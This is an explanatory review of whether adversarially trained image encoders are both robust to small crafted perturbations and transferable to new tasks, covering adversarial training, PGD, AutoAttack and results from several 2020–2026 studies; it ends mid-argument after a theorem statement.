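# Can Learned Visual Representations Be Both Adversarially Robust and Transferable?

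## What do adversarial robustness and transferability mean for an image encoder?

An image encoder is the part of a neural network that turns an image into a feature vector, a list of numbers that summarises what the image contains. Engineers usually train an encoder once on a large collection of images, then reuse it for many purposes, from sorting photographs to reading medical scans. An encoder is transferable to the degree that its features are useful for tasks and kinds of image that were not part of its training. Transferability saves data and computation. An encoder is adversarially robust to the degree that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, don't change the result. Adversarial robustness began as a computer security concern.

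### Encoders, heads and reuse

The encoder $f$ maps an image $x$ to a feature vector, and the head $g$, a small classifier, maps that vector to one score per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score in $g(f(x))$.

ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, is the usual source task, the task on which $f$ learns its features. Suppose an engineer then wants to tell aircraft models apart, which is the target task. FGVC Aircraft, a common benchmark for this, has 100 classes, 6,667 training images and 3,333 test images (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018, *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*). That leaves about 67 training images per class, very few for a network with tens of millions of weights. So the engineer replaces the ImageNet head with a new 100-way head and trains on the aircraft photographs, starting from features learned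 from over a million images. Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, list faster training, less computation and better generalisation than training from scratch among the benefits of this practice.

Classifiers built on a shared encoder also share its weaknesses. In the threat model of *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), an attacker downloads a public encoder, uses it to craft altered images, and with them attacks any classifier that someone else has built on that encoder, even a fine-tuned one.

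### The perturbation budget

A perturbation $\delta$ is a set of small changes to the colour values of an image. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ limits its size in some norm, so that the attacker may choose any image in the ball

$$B_p(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the size of a perturbation as the largest change to any single value, and the $\ell_2$ norm measures it as the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

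Image files normally store the red, green and blue values of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive them divided by 255. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every colour value in the image by up to four levels, about 1.6% of the range. A mid-grey pixel of (128, 128, 128) could become (132, 124, 132).

An $\ell_2$ budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. With $\varepsilon=2$, the attacker can change four of them from 0 to 255, or shift all of them by about 1.3 levels. Budgets in different norms therefore can't be compared directly. Changing every value of such an image by 4/255 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ size of about 6.1. Ngnawé and colleagues give 4/255 and 8/255 as the common $\ell_\infty$ choices, and *A Guide to Robust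 Generalization* (2025) tests at 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ and at 2 in $\ell_2$.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the ball, so it can never exceed clean accuracy.

Strictly, both figures belong to the pair of $f$ and $g$, since an encoder alone assigns no labels. What one can ask of $f$ alone is how far its features move. If the head is linear, with a weight vector $w_i$ for each class $i$, then a perturbation changes the gap between the scores of classes $i$ and $j$ by

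$$(w_i-w_j)\cdot\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big)\;\le\;\|w_i-w_j\|_2\,\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 .$$

The prediction holds as long as the correct class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than this amount. Features that barely change under attack therefore help any linear head placed on them. They do not guarantee robustness on a new task, because two variants of the same airliner may have such similar features that a very small change can make the head confuse the two.

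### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L$, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. In *adversarial training*, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put in its standard form, the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

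Here $(x,y)$ is an image with its label, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal D$. The attacker solves the inner maximisation to find the perturbation that most increases the current network's loss, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation to find weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. If the resulting loss is close to zero, no attack within the budget can succeed on that distribution.

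In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of images, the training program attacks the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. Mądry and colleagues point out that real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

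A robust encoder is one trained with this procedure, and a standard encoder is one trained without it. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained their robust encoders on ImageNet with an $\ell_2$ ball, so the $\varepsilon$ for those encoders is not comparable with a test budget of 4/255. The procedure requires about ten times as much computation as ordinary training when each attack takes ten steps, and it generally lowers clean accuracy on the source task.

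### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in the $\ell_\infty$ case goes as follows.

1. Pick a random starting image inside the ball around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value, which shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.
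3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Project back: clip any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original to the edge of its allowed range, and keep all values valid as colours.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

Each step computes $x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$, where $\Pi$ is the projection. For CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two colour levels each and a budget of eight levels. A colour value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. If it starts at 125 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 127, then to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. For an $\ell_2$ budget, the attack follows the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length, rather than its sign, and shrinks the whole perturbation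 whenever its length exceeds $\varepsilon$.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone.

### When to believe a robustness figure

A successful attack shows that a network is vulnerable at an image, but when an attack fails, a different one might still succeed. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is.

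*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two problems with plain PGD. Its fixed step size may suit one network but not another. And when a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss can round to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. The paper's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four succeeds.

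AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published models, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. One defence kept 89.48% accuracy against the first of AutoAttack's four attacks and 0.00% against the second. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they had measured with 20-step PGD. Networks without adversarial training usually keep little accuracy under AutoAttack. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, nearly all such networks fell below 10%.

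Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test, and later work supports their caution. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an *adaptive attack* as one built after the defence is fully specified, by an attacker who knows how the defence works and is restricted only by the threat model. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used such attacks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) to break thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had already passed some adaptive test by their own designers.

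A more recent case shows how large the gap can be. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a classifier that adds random noise to an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack. The evaluators then attacked a copy that combined the predictions more simply, averaged the gradients over many random runs, and tried the resulting images on the real defence. Accuracy fell to about 11%. The test used only 100 images, but a drop of 50 points is much too large to be explained by sampling error. Evaluators can make mistakes too. One of the defence's designers found a bug in an earlier version of this evaluation that allowed perturbations larger than the budget.

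Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly contradicts this. Its program assembles attacks from known components, and on 10 of 24 defences it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. However, it can search only the components that someone has supplied. Adversarial training has withstood these successive attacks better than most alternatives, which is why it dominates work on robust encoders. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes it as still robust in practice, though it scales poorly with model size and its protection does not extend to other types of perturbation.

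A credible robustness test of a reused encoder attacks the whole adapted network, including the new head, using the target task's labels. Images crafted to fool the original ImageNet head may miss the weaknesses of a network adapted to classify aircraft.

### Four ways to test transfer

*Linear probing* freezes $f$ and trains only a linear head on the target task, so the result depends on what the features already contain. *Full fine-tuning* starts from the encoder and updates all the weights. The best standard encoder of Salman and colleagues reached 38.52% accuracy on Aircraft with linear probing and 86.19% with full fine-tuning. Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 networks on 12 datasets and found that full fine-tuning was more accurate in 179 of the 192 combinations.

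However, high accuracy after full fine-tuning may have little to do with the pretrained encoder. On Aircraft, Kornblith and colleagues obtained 89.0% by fine-tuning an Inception v4 network pretrained on ImageNet, and 88.8% by training the same architecture from random weights. Aircraft is an extreme case, since pretraining clearly helped on most of their datasets, but it shows why a linear probe tests the features more directly.

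*Zero-shot classification* involves no training on the target task. It needs an encoder such as OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions and comes with a matching text encoder $t$. The user writes a short description $c_k$ of each class, such as "a photo of a Boeing 737", and the vectors $t(c_k)$ replace the head. The predicted class is the one whose text vector is closest in angle to the image vector: $\arg\max_k \cos(f(x),t(c_k))$.

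A test under *domain shift* keeps the classes but changes how the images look. For example, a classifier trained on daylight photographs of aircraft might be tested on drawings of aircraft or photographs taken in fog. No adversary chooses these changes, and they can be far larger than 4/255 at every pixel, so robustness within a small ball does not by itself imply good performance under domain shift.

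"Transfer" also has an unrelated meaning in this field. In *attack transfer*, an adversarial image made for one model, without access to a second, also fools the second. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found that adversarial images made on the standard CLIP encoder transferred only weakly to robust encoders, while those made on one robust encoder transferred better to other robust encoders. This result concerns shared weaknesses and has no bearing on whether an encoder's features suit a new task.

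### Three outcomes on the target task

Claims that robust encoders "transfer well" can refer to any of three measurements on the target task. The first is clean accuracy. The second is robust accuracy after ordinary adaptation, meaning linear probing or fine-tuning on unaltered images. The third is robust accuracy after *robust fine-tuning*, which applies adversarial training again, this time on the target task.

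The table gives invented figures for three imaginary encoders on aircraft recognition. The budget is 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$, and all the numbers are percentages.

| Encoder (invented) | Clean accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Robust accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Robust accuracy, robust fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 3 | 36 |
| B | 81 | 27 | 33 |
| C | 85 | 1 | 41 |

Encoder A would suit a plane-spotting app that nobody has a reason to attack. A security team that can run robust fine-tuning would choose C, although C has almost no robustness without it. B ranks last in two of the three columns, but it is the only sensible choice for someone who needs robustness and cannot run adversarial training on every new task.

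That saving makes the middle column attractive. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes the hope that developers could do adversarial training once, during pretraining, and later tasks would inherit the robustness with little extra computation. The paper proves that this can work, but only for simplified networks and artificial data, not for photographs of aircraft.

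The table omits clean accuracy after robust fine-tuning, which can be much lower than the figure in the first column. When Ngnawé and colleagues robustly fine-tuned two standard encoders on five datasets with a fixed budget of 4/255, clean accuracy was at least 10% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. The robust accuracies in the last column are therefore hard to interpret without the same network's clean accuracy.

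## Do adversarially trained encoders give higher accuracy on new tasks?

Some do on unaltered images. In July 2020, several research groups reported that encoders trained adversarially on ImageNet could reach higher clean accuracy on new tasks than standard encoders, even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself.

The result was unexpected because Kornblith and colleagues had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy generally transfer better, and adversarial training lowers ImageNet accuracy. For ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues measured 75.80% on ImageNet after standard training and 62.83% after adversarial training with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3. But there was also a reason to expect robust encoders to transfer better. Earlier work had shown that one can roughly reconstruct an image from its robust feature vector, which is much harder with standard features. Some researchers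 took this as a sign that robust encoders rely on patterns closer to those that people use, and such patterns might suit many tasks.

### The comparison on twelve datasets

Salman and colleagues used ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and two variants of ResNet-50 with layers twice and four times as wide (WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4). They trained each network on ImageNet both in the standard way and adversarially at nine $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.01 to 5, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The attack used in adversarial training took three steps.

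They then adapted the encoders to 12 classification datasets. These include fine-grained datasets such as Birdsnap (500 bird species) and Stanford Cars (196 car models), as well as datasets of everyday objects (Caltech-101 and Caltech-256), textures (DTD) and scenes (SUN397). Training sets ranged from 2,040 images for Flowers to 75,750 for Food. For each dataset, they searched for the best network and $\varepsilon$, then repeated that configuration with new random seeds and averaged ten trials. The table gives the clean accuracies in percent.

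| Target dataset | Linear probing, robust | Linear probing, standard | Full fine-tuning, robust | Full fine-tuning, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 44.24 | 38.52 | 86.26 | 86.19 |
| Birdsnap | 50.75 | 48.40 | 76.41 | 75.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.50 | 81.29 | 98.70 | 97.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.16 | 60.08 | 89.22 | 86.20 |
| Caltech-101 | 92.54 | 90.01 | 95.67 | 94.85 |
| Caltech-256 | 85.16 | 82.87 | 87.92 | 86.54 |
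| Cars | 51.35 | 44.54 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| DTD | 70.38 | 70.32 | 77.05 | 76.11 |
| Flowers | 92.05 | 91.83 | 96.94 | 97.13 |
| Food | 69.32 | 65.73 | 89.10 | 88.61 |
| Pets | 92.08 | 91.92 | 94.36 | 94.43 |
| SUN397 | 58.80 | 56.02 | 64.97 | 63.90 |

With linear probing, the robust encoder is more accurate than the standard one on every dataset, by about 5 points on average. Without the two CIFAR datasets, the average lead is under 3 points. With full fine-tuning, the average lead falls to less than 1 point. The robust encoder leads by 0.5 to 3 points on eight datasets, and the two are within 0.2 points of each other on Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets. Differences that small can reverse between sets of runs. Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, a post about the same project, reports slightly different figures, in which the standard encoder is ahead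 on Flowers with linear probing and on Aircraft with full fine-tuning.

The search also favoured robust encoders, because it covered nine values of $\varepsilon$ for each network but only one setting for the standard encoder. New seeds guard against picking a lucky run, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing $\varepsilon$ separately for each dataset. An engineer with one target task and some validation images can also choose $\varepsilon$ this way, but someone who wants a single encoder for all twelve tasks has to use the same $\varepsilon$ for all of them.

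Salman and colleagues also used ResNet-50 encoders as the starting point for object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object, and for instance segmentation, in which it marks the object's exact outline. Both tasks are usually scored by average precision (AP), which is higher when a system finds more of the objects and locates them more accurately. Replacing the standard encoder with the best robust one raised box AP from 52.80 to 53.87 on the PASCAL VOC dataset and from 39.61 to 40.13 on the larger COCO dataset. For segmentation on COCO, outline AP rose from 36.98 to 37.23. These gains are small, and again each robust score is the best from several budgets. On COCO detection, a slightly different standard ResNet-50, for which the detection software's settings had been tuned, scored 0.07 points higher than the best robust encoder.

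### The best budget is often close to zero

The encoders called "robust" in these experiments were trained with budgets ranging from 0.01 to 5. An attacker would use up the smallest budget by changing a single colour value by about 2.5 of its 255 levels. Salman and colleagues report that the best budgets were 3.0 for CIFAR-10 and 1.0 for CIFAR-100, and that budgets about ten times smaller tended to work better on the other datasets.

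In their detailed linear-probing results, all four networks did best on CIFAR-100 at a budget of $\varepsilon=3$. The value of 1.0 fits full fine-tuning, where the widest network did best at that budget. On nine of the ten other datasets, the widest network's best linear-probing result came at a budget between 0.01 and 0.05, which is 60 to 300 times smaller than 3, and on Caltech-101 it came at 0.25. The best budget also depends on the network. On Aircraft, the three narrower networks did best at 0.5 or 1.

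The next table shows linear-probing accuracy for WRN-50-4 on a selection of the datasets.

| Target dataset | Standard | $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.81 | 89.90 | 93.73 | 95.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.68 | 72.88 | 78.73 | 81.08 |
| Aircraft | 35.74 | 43.76 | 43.38 | 40.88 |
| Birdsnap | 45.45 | 50.72 | 46.53 | 39.91 |
| Food | 65.04 | 69.26 | 65.53 | 60.48 |
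| Pets | 91.83 | 91.82 | 90.23 | 86.75 |
| SUN397 | 55.92 | 58.75 | 55.74 | 52.21 |

At $\varepsilon=3$, this network was less accurate than its standard counterpart on eight of the 12 datasets. ResNet-50 at the same budget was less accurate on nine, and its accuracy on Birdsnap fell from 48.35% to 37.10%. So the encoder that transfers best is often not robust by security standards, since the $\ell_2$ budget of 2 used in some current robustness tests is 200 times larger than a training budget of 0.01. The main table gives little evidence about how well encoders that can withstand a serious attack transfer.

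Moving from standard training to $\varepsilon=0.01$ raised WRN-50-4's accuracy by 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 points on CIFAR-100. The same change moved the narrower networks' CIFAR-10 results by only −1.6 to +2.5 points. Salman and colleagues do not explain WRN-50-4's large gain. Very mild adversarial training may act as a regulariser, a constraint that keeps a network from fitting its source data too closely, and the widest network may benefit most from this. The pattern could also come from a peculiarity of the one standard-trained WRN-50-4.

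Many of the best results for robust encoders come from WRN-50-4. With the best perturbation budget chosen for each dataset, the robust WRN-50-4 beat the standard version by an average of 3.8 points in linear probing on the ten datasets other than CIFAR. The average gain for ResNet-50 was 1.4 points, and it was below 1 point on Birdsnap, Caltech-256, Flowers, Food, Pets and SUN397.

### Image resolution

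Salman and colleagues suspected that the CIFAR datasets favour a much larger budget than the others because their classes can be told apart with less detail. Telling a ship from a frog depends on larger patterns, whereas telling two bird species apart may depend on faint markings that an encoder trained at a large $\varepsilon$ has learned to ignore. They illustrated this problem with an imaginary task in which a single pixel decides the class.

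Image size increases the difference. CIFAR images are 32 by 32 pixels, and the test procedure enlarges them to 256 by 256 before cropping, so each original pixel spreads over about 64 new ones. This increases the $\ell_2$ distance between two images roughly eightfold, so two CIFAR classes are further apart, relative to a given $\varepsilon$, than they would be at the original size.

To test the idea, the researchers shrank the images of all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The curves of accuracy against $\varepsilon$ then looked much like those for CIFAR. In linear probing with ResNet-50, accuracy on every dataset peaked at an $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 5. On Aircraft, it rose from 15.87% with the standard encoder to 28.59% at $\varepsilon=3$, and on Pets it rose from 53.98% to 70.16% at $\varepsilon=1$. Full fine-tuning again narrowed the gaps, to about 2 points on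 Aircraft and 1 on Pets.

On the original Caltech-101 photographs, the standard ResNet-50 scored 88.95% and the one trained at $\varepsilon=3$ scored 87.43%. After the photographs were shrunk, the standard encoder scored 56.55% and the robust one scored 78.86%. The standard encoder lost almost four times as many percentage points as the robust one.

Shrinking the images removes fine detail, as the hypothesis requires, but also makes them blurry, unlike the ImageNet photographs the encoders were trained on. The robust encoders may simply tolerate blur better. Salman and colleagues do not treat the experiment as conclusive and call for further exploration. Under either explanation, an engineer with sharp photographs should not expect gains like those on CIFAR, because the largest gains in the study came from tiny images that the researchers had enlarged.

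### Source accuracy and network width

Salman and colleagues proposed that robustness and ImageNet accuracy have separate effects on transfer. Adversarial training would then help transfer by changing the features and hurt it by lowering ImageNet accuracy, and the best $\varepsilon$ would be the one where the gain most exceeds the loss.

If so, source accuracy should still predict transfer among encoders with the same $\varepsilon$. The researchers trained six other architectures, from the large DenseNet-161 to the small MNASNet, both in the standard way and adversarially at $\varepsilon=3$, then fully fine-tuned them. They calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in target accuracy that a straight-line fit on ImageNet accuracy explains. On CIFAR-10, $R^2$ was 0.97 for the robust encoders and 0.79 for the standard ones.

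The relation was about as strong on CIFAR-100 and Caltech-256, but on Pets $R^2$ was 0.72 for the robust encoders and 0.87 for the standard ones, and on Flowers it was below 0.5 for both. With only six networks in each group, one outlier can change $R^2$ a lot. On Flowers, the robust MNASNet reached just 26.98%, while the other five robust networks were above 91%. Still, the overall pattern suggests that a more accurate robust encoder would usually transfer better than a less accurate one with the same budget. A robust encoder may still transfer worse than a standard one, however. DenseNet-161 at $\varepsilon=3$ did better than its standard version on the two CIFAR datasets and worse on the other five for which the paper gives these results.

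In linear probing on Birdsnap, extra width lowered the accuracy of standard encoders but raised that of robust ones. The standard ResNet-50 scored 48.35%, the double-width version 47.54% and the quadruple-width version 45.45%. With adversarial training at $\varepsilon=3$, the same three architectures scored 37.10%, 38.23% and 39.91%. Similar trends on other datasets led the researchers to suggest that still wider networks might increase the advantage of robust encoders, though they would require more computation. On Birdsnap, however, the extra width recovered only part of the accuracy lost through adversarial training at $\varepsilon=3$.

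### Few images and short training

*Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues, 2020), the other large study of that month, looked at how much data the target task provides. It compared a standard ResNet-50 with three robust ones, one trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 and two with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The targets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers (SVHN), handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The researchers fine-tuned 14,400 models in total, retraining the head and up to the last nine blocks of layers on as few as 100 images.

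Retraining one or three blocks worked best. With three blocks retrained, the $\ell_2$ encoder had its greatest advantage when data were scarce, as the clean accuracies for two of the datasets show.

| Target training images | SVHN, standard | SVHN, robust | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.50 | 37.90 | 48.49 | 51.89 |
| 400 | 37.30 | 61.97 | 66.84 | 71.65 |
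| 1,600 | 62.14 | 77.84 | 79.74 | 83.76 |
| 6,400 | 82.63 | 90.46 | 87.28 | 90.91 |
| All | 95.33 | 96.02 | 95.36 | 95.86 |

With 400 house-number images, the robust encoder was almost 25 points more accurate than the standard one. With all 73,257, its lead was under 1 point, and a network trained from random weights beat both, with 96.53% accuracy. The robust encoders also learned faster. With 3,200 target images, the $\ell_2$ encoder was ahead on all six datasets after both 11 and 21 passes through the data. These are the most useful results in the early literature for a developer with little labelled data or computing time.

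All six datasets, however, consist of small images that Utrera and colleagues enlarged to suit an ImageNet network. Salman and colleagues found that large budgets help most with such images, so the study can't show whether a few hundred sharp photographs of birds would give the same result. The best budget also varied among the six datasets. The encoder trained at 8/255 generally did worse than the one trained at 4/255 on the CIFAR datasets, but often did better on KMNIST. Utrera and colleagues suggest that a larger budget destroys low-level features from ImageNet that are useful for the CIFAR classes.

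The direction of the adversarial perturbation also mattered somewhat. Utrera and colleagues found that a source encoder trained on images with random noise transferred better than the standard one, but adversarially trained encoders transferred better still. Training with one attack step worked almost as well as training with twenty.

A third paper from July 2020, *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues), partly agrees. It reports that adversarial training can improve linear probing on new tasks, and it describes a trade-off between transferability and source accuracy. But Shafahi and colleagues had earlier found that a robust ImageNet encoder was less accurate than a standard one on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Utrera and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the $\ell_\infty$ constraint that Shafahi's group used in training. The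 norm alone probably doesn't explain it, because Utrera's and Salman's groups both found gains on CIFAR with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255.

### Shapes, textures and influential images

Utrera and colleagues thought that robust encoders transfer well because they depend more on shape and less on surface texture. They tested this on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with each photograph repainted in the style of an artwork, so the object keeps its outline but loses its natural texture. Without further training, the robust encoder ($\ell_2$ budget 3) classified 20.1% of these images correctly, compared with 11.4% for the standard encoder. After fine-tuning on Stylized ImageNet, the robust encoder reached 64.2% and the standard encoder 36.1%.

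A preference for shape does not fully explain why adversarially trained encoders transfer well. Salman and colleagues compared their robust encoders with encoders trained on Stylized ImageNet, a set of repainted images on which encoders learn to disregard texture without adversarial training. The robust encoders transferred better on every dataset in the comparison.

Utrera and colleagues also examined which training images most influenced a fine-tuned network's predictions. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the loss on one test image would change if a particular training image counted slightly more. For encoders fine-tuned on 3,200 CIFAR-10 images, the most influential training image belonged to the same class as the test image in 78.6% of cases with the robust encoder and 55.1% with the standard one. For one test image of a blue car, the robust encoder's most influential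 training image was a similar blue car, and the standard encoder's was a red truck.

The gap of more than 20 points is much larger than the difference in accuracy between the two networks, so better classification alone does not explain it. The gap suggests that the robust encoder places visually similar objects closer together, which would help when labelled examples are few. But this is a correlation on one dataset of tiny images, and it does not show whether that arrangement of the features causes the better transfer.

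### Comparisons since 2020

The 2020 results are evidence about an older generation of encoders, since all these experiments used convolutional networks and labelled ImageNet images. Developers have since moved largely to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, and to self-supervised training, which needs no labels. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the twelve-dataset test on these newer encoders, comparing standard and robust versions with the same architecture and training data at values of $\varepsilon$ from almost zero upwards.

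Recent studies only partly address the question that Salman and colleagues asked. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40 pretrained encoders, including robust ones, but adapts them by robust fine-tuning, so its clean accuracies do not answer that question. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports clean accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. On Aircraft, seven self-supervised encoders scored between 79.35% and 86.95%, and a supervised one scored 85.08%. However, these eight encoders differ in how they learned from images, and the study does not compare each with an adversarially trained version.

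*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) comes closest to contradicting Salman and colleagues' finding. It tested self-supervised encoders on classification, segmentation and depth estimation, and found that adversarially fine-tuning the whole encoder substantially lowered clean performance. Both findings can be true, because this procedure adds adversarial training to an encoder that has already learned its features, whereas Salman and colleagues trained theirs adversarially from the start.

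At the largest scale, researchers have concentrated on systems that combine images and text. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) uses two vision transformers with 632 million and 1 billion weights, adversarially trained at 4/255, as the image encoder of a model that answers questions about pictures. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two encoders of this kind, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, keep strong zero-shot performance, while medium-sized robust encoders struggle. The large encoders had adversarial pretraining on image-text pairs from the web before their training on ImageNet, while the medium-sized ones learned only from ImageNet-scale data. The two groups therefore differ in both size and training data, and the standard reference is a smaller CLIP encoder, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy.

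One modern comparison does match each robust encoder with the standard encoder it came from. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) finds that robust CLIP encoders predict human judgements of image similarity 3 to 7% more accurately on unaltered images. This is a much narrower test than recognising new classes of object.

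## Is robustness itself the cause of better transfer?

Adversarial training makes an encoder harder to fool, makes its features less sensitive to small changes in an image, and usually lowers its accuracy on the source task. The transfer gains that researchers reported in 2020 could come from robustness itself or from something that accompanies it. The difference matters to developers who don't expect attackers, because they would prefer a procedure that gives the same benefit with less compute.

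### Fragile models can transfer well

*Adversarially Robust Models may not Transfer Better* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argues that robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for better transfer. It attributes the improvement to regularisation, meaning any constraint that limits which functions an encoder can learn.

The argument starts from a toy example. Suppose natural images occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible images, as a sheet of paper takes up almost none of the room around it. Any ball around a point on the surface, however small, then contains points off the surface. The source and target tasks use the same natural images but have different correct answers. A model learns the source task and is then applied to the target task without retraining.

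All the unaltered test images lie on the surface, so the model's clean performance on both tasks depends only on its outputs there. But an attacker can move images off the surface. Two models can have the same outputs on every natural image, and so transfer equally well, while one of them is badly wrong just off the surface. Correcting those errors would make that model robust without improving its transfer, so robustness is not sufficient for better transfer. It is not necessary either, because the fragile model already transfers as well as the robust one.

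The same reasoning applies to real encoders. Clean accuracy on a new task depends only on the features of unaltered images, so an encoder's behaviour on attacked images can't directly raise it. Robustness can help only indirectly, if training for it also improves the features of unaltered images. The toy example doesn't show how large this effect is. A real network uses the same weights on and off the surface, so changing its behaviour in one place usually changes it in the other.

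### Relative and absolute transfer

Xu and colleagues mostly study *relative* transfer, which compares performance on the target task with performance on the source task. *Absolute* transfer is simply performance on the target task. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of encoders that a training method can produce, $f$ the encoder it does produce, and $g_S$ the head trained with it on the source task. The relative transferability loss is

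$$\tau=\inf_{g}\,\ell_T(g\circ f)-\ell_S(g_S\circ f),$$

where $\ell_S$ and $\ell_T$ are the average losses on the source and target tasks, and the infimum picks the best new head for the target. A small $\tau$ means that the encoder does almost as well on the target as on the source.

Xu and colleagues also add regularisation to the toy example by capping the average size of the model's output at $c$. They prove that lowering $c$ never increases the relative loss. The best capped model is a scaled-down copy of the correct source function. The table shows an invented case in which the correct output is always $(1,0)$ on the source task and $(0.8,0.6)$ on the target task. The loss is the distance between the model's output and the correct one.

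| Cap $c$ | Model's output | Source loss | Target loss | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A mild cap improves the model's performance on the target task. Stricter caps worsen it, but the relative loss keeps falling because performance on the source task worsens faster. The relative loss is lowest when the model outputs zero for every input.

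### Why a smaller class of encoders tightens the bound

For the general case, Xu and colleagues define a distance between the two tasks that also depends on the set of available encoders:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(S,T)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big|\inf_g\ell_S(g\circ f)-\inf_g\ell_T(g\circ f)\Big|.$$

For each encoder in $\mathcal F$, one finds the best possible head for each task and takes the difference between the two losses. The distance is the largest difference that any encoder in the set produces. Their Theorem 2.5 states that

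$$\tau\le d_{\mathcal F}(S,T).$$

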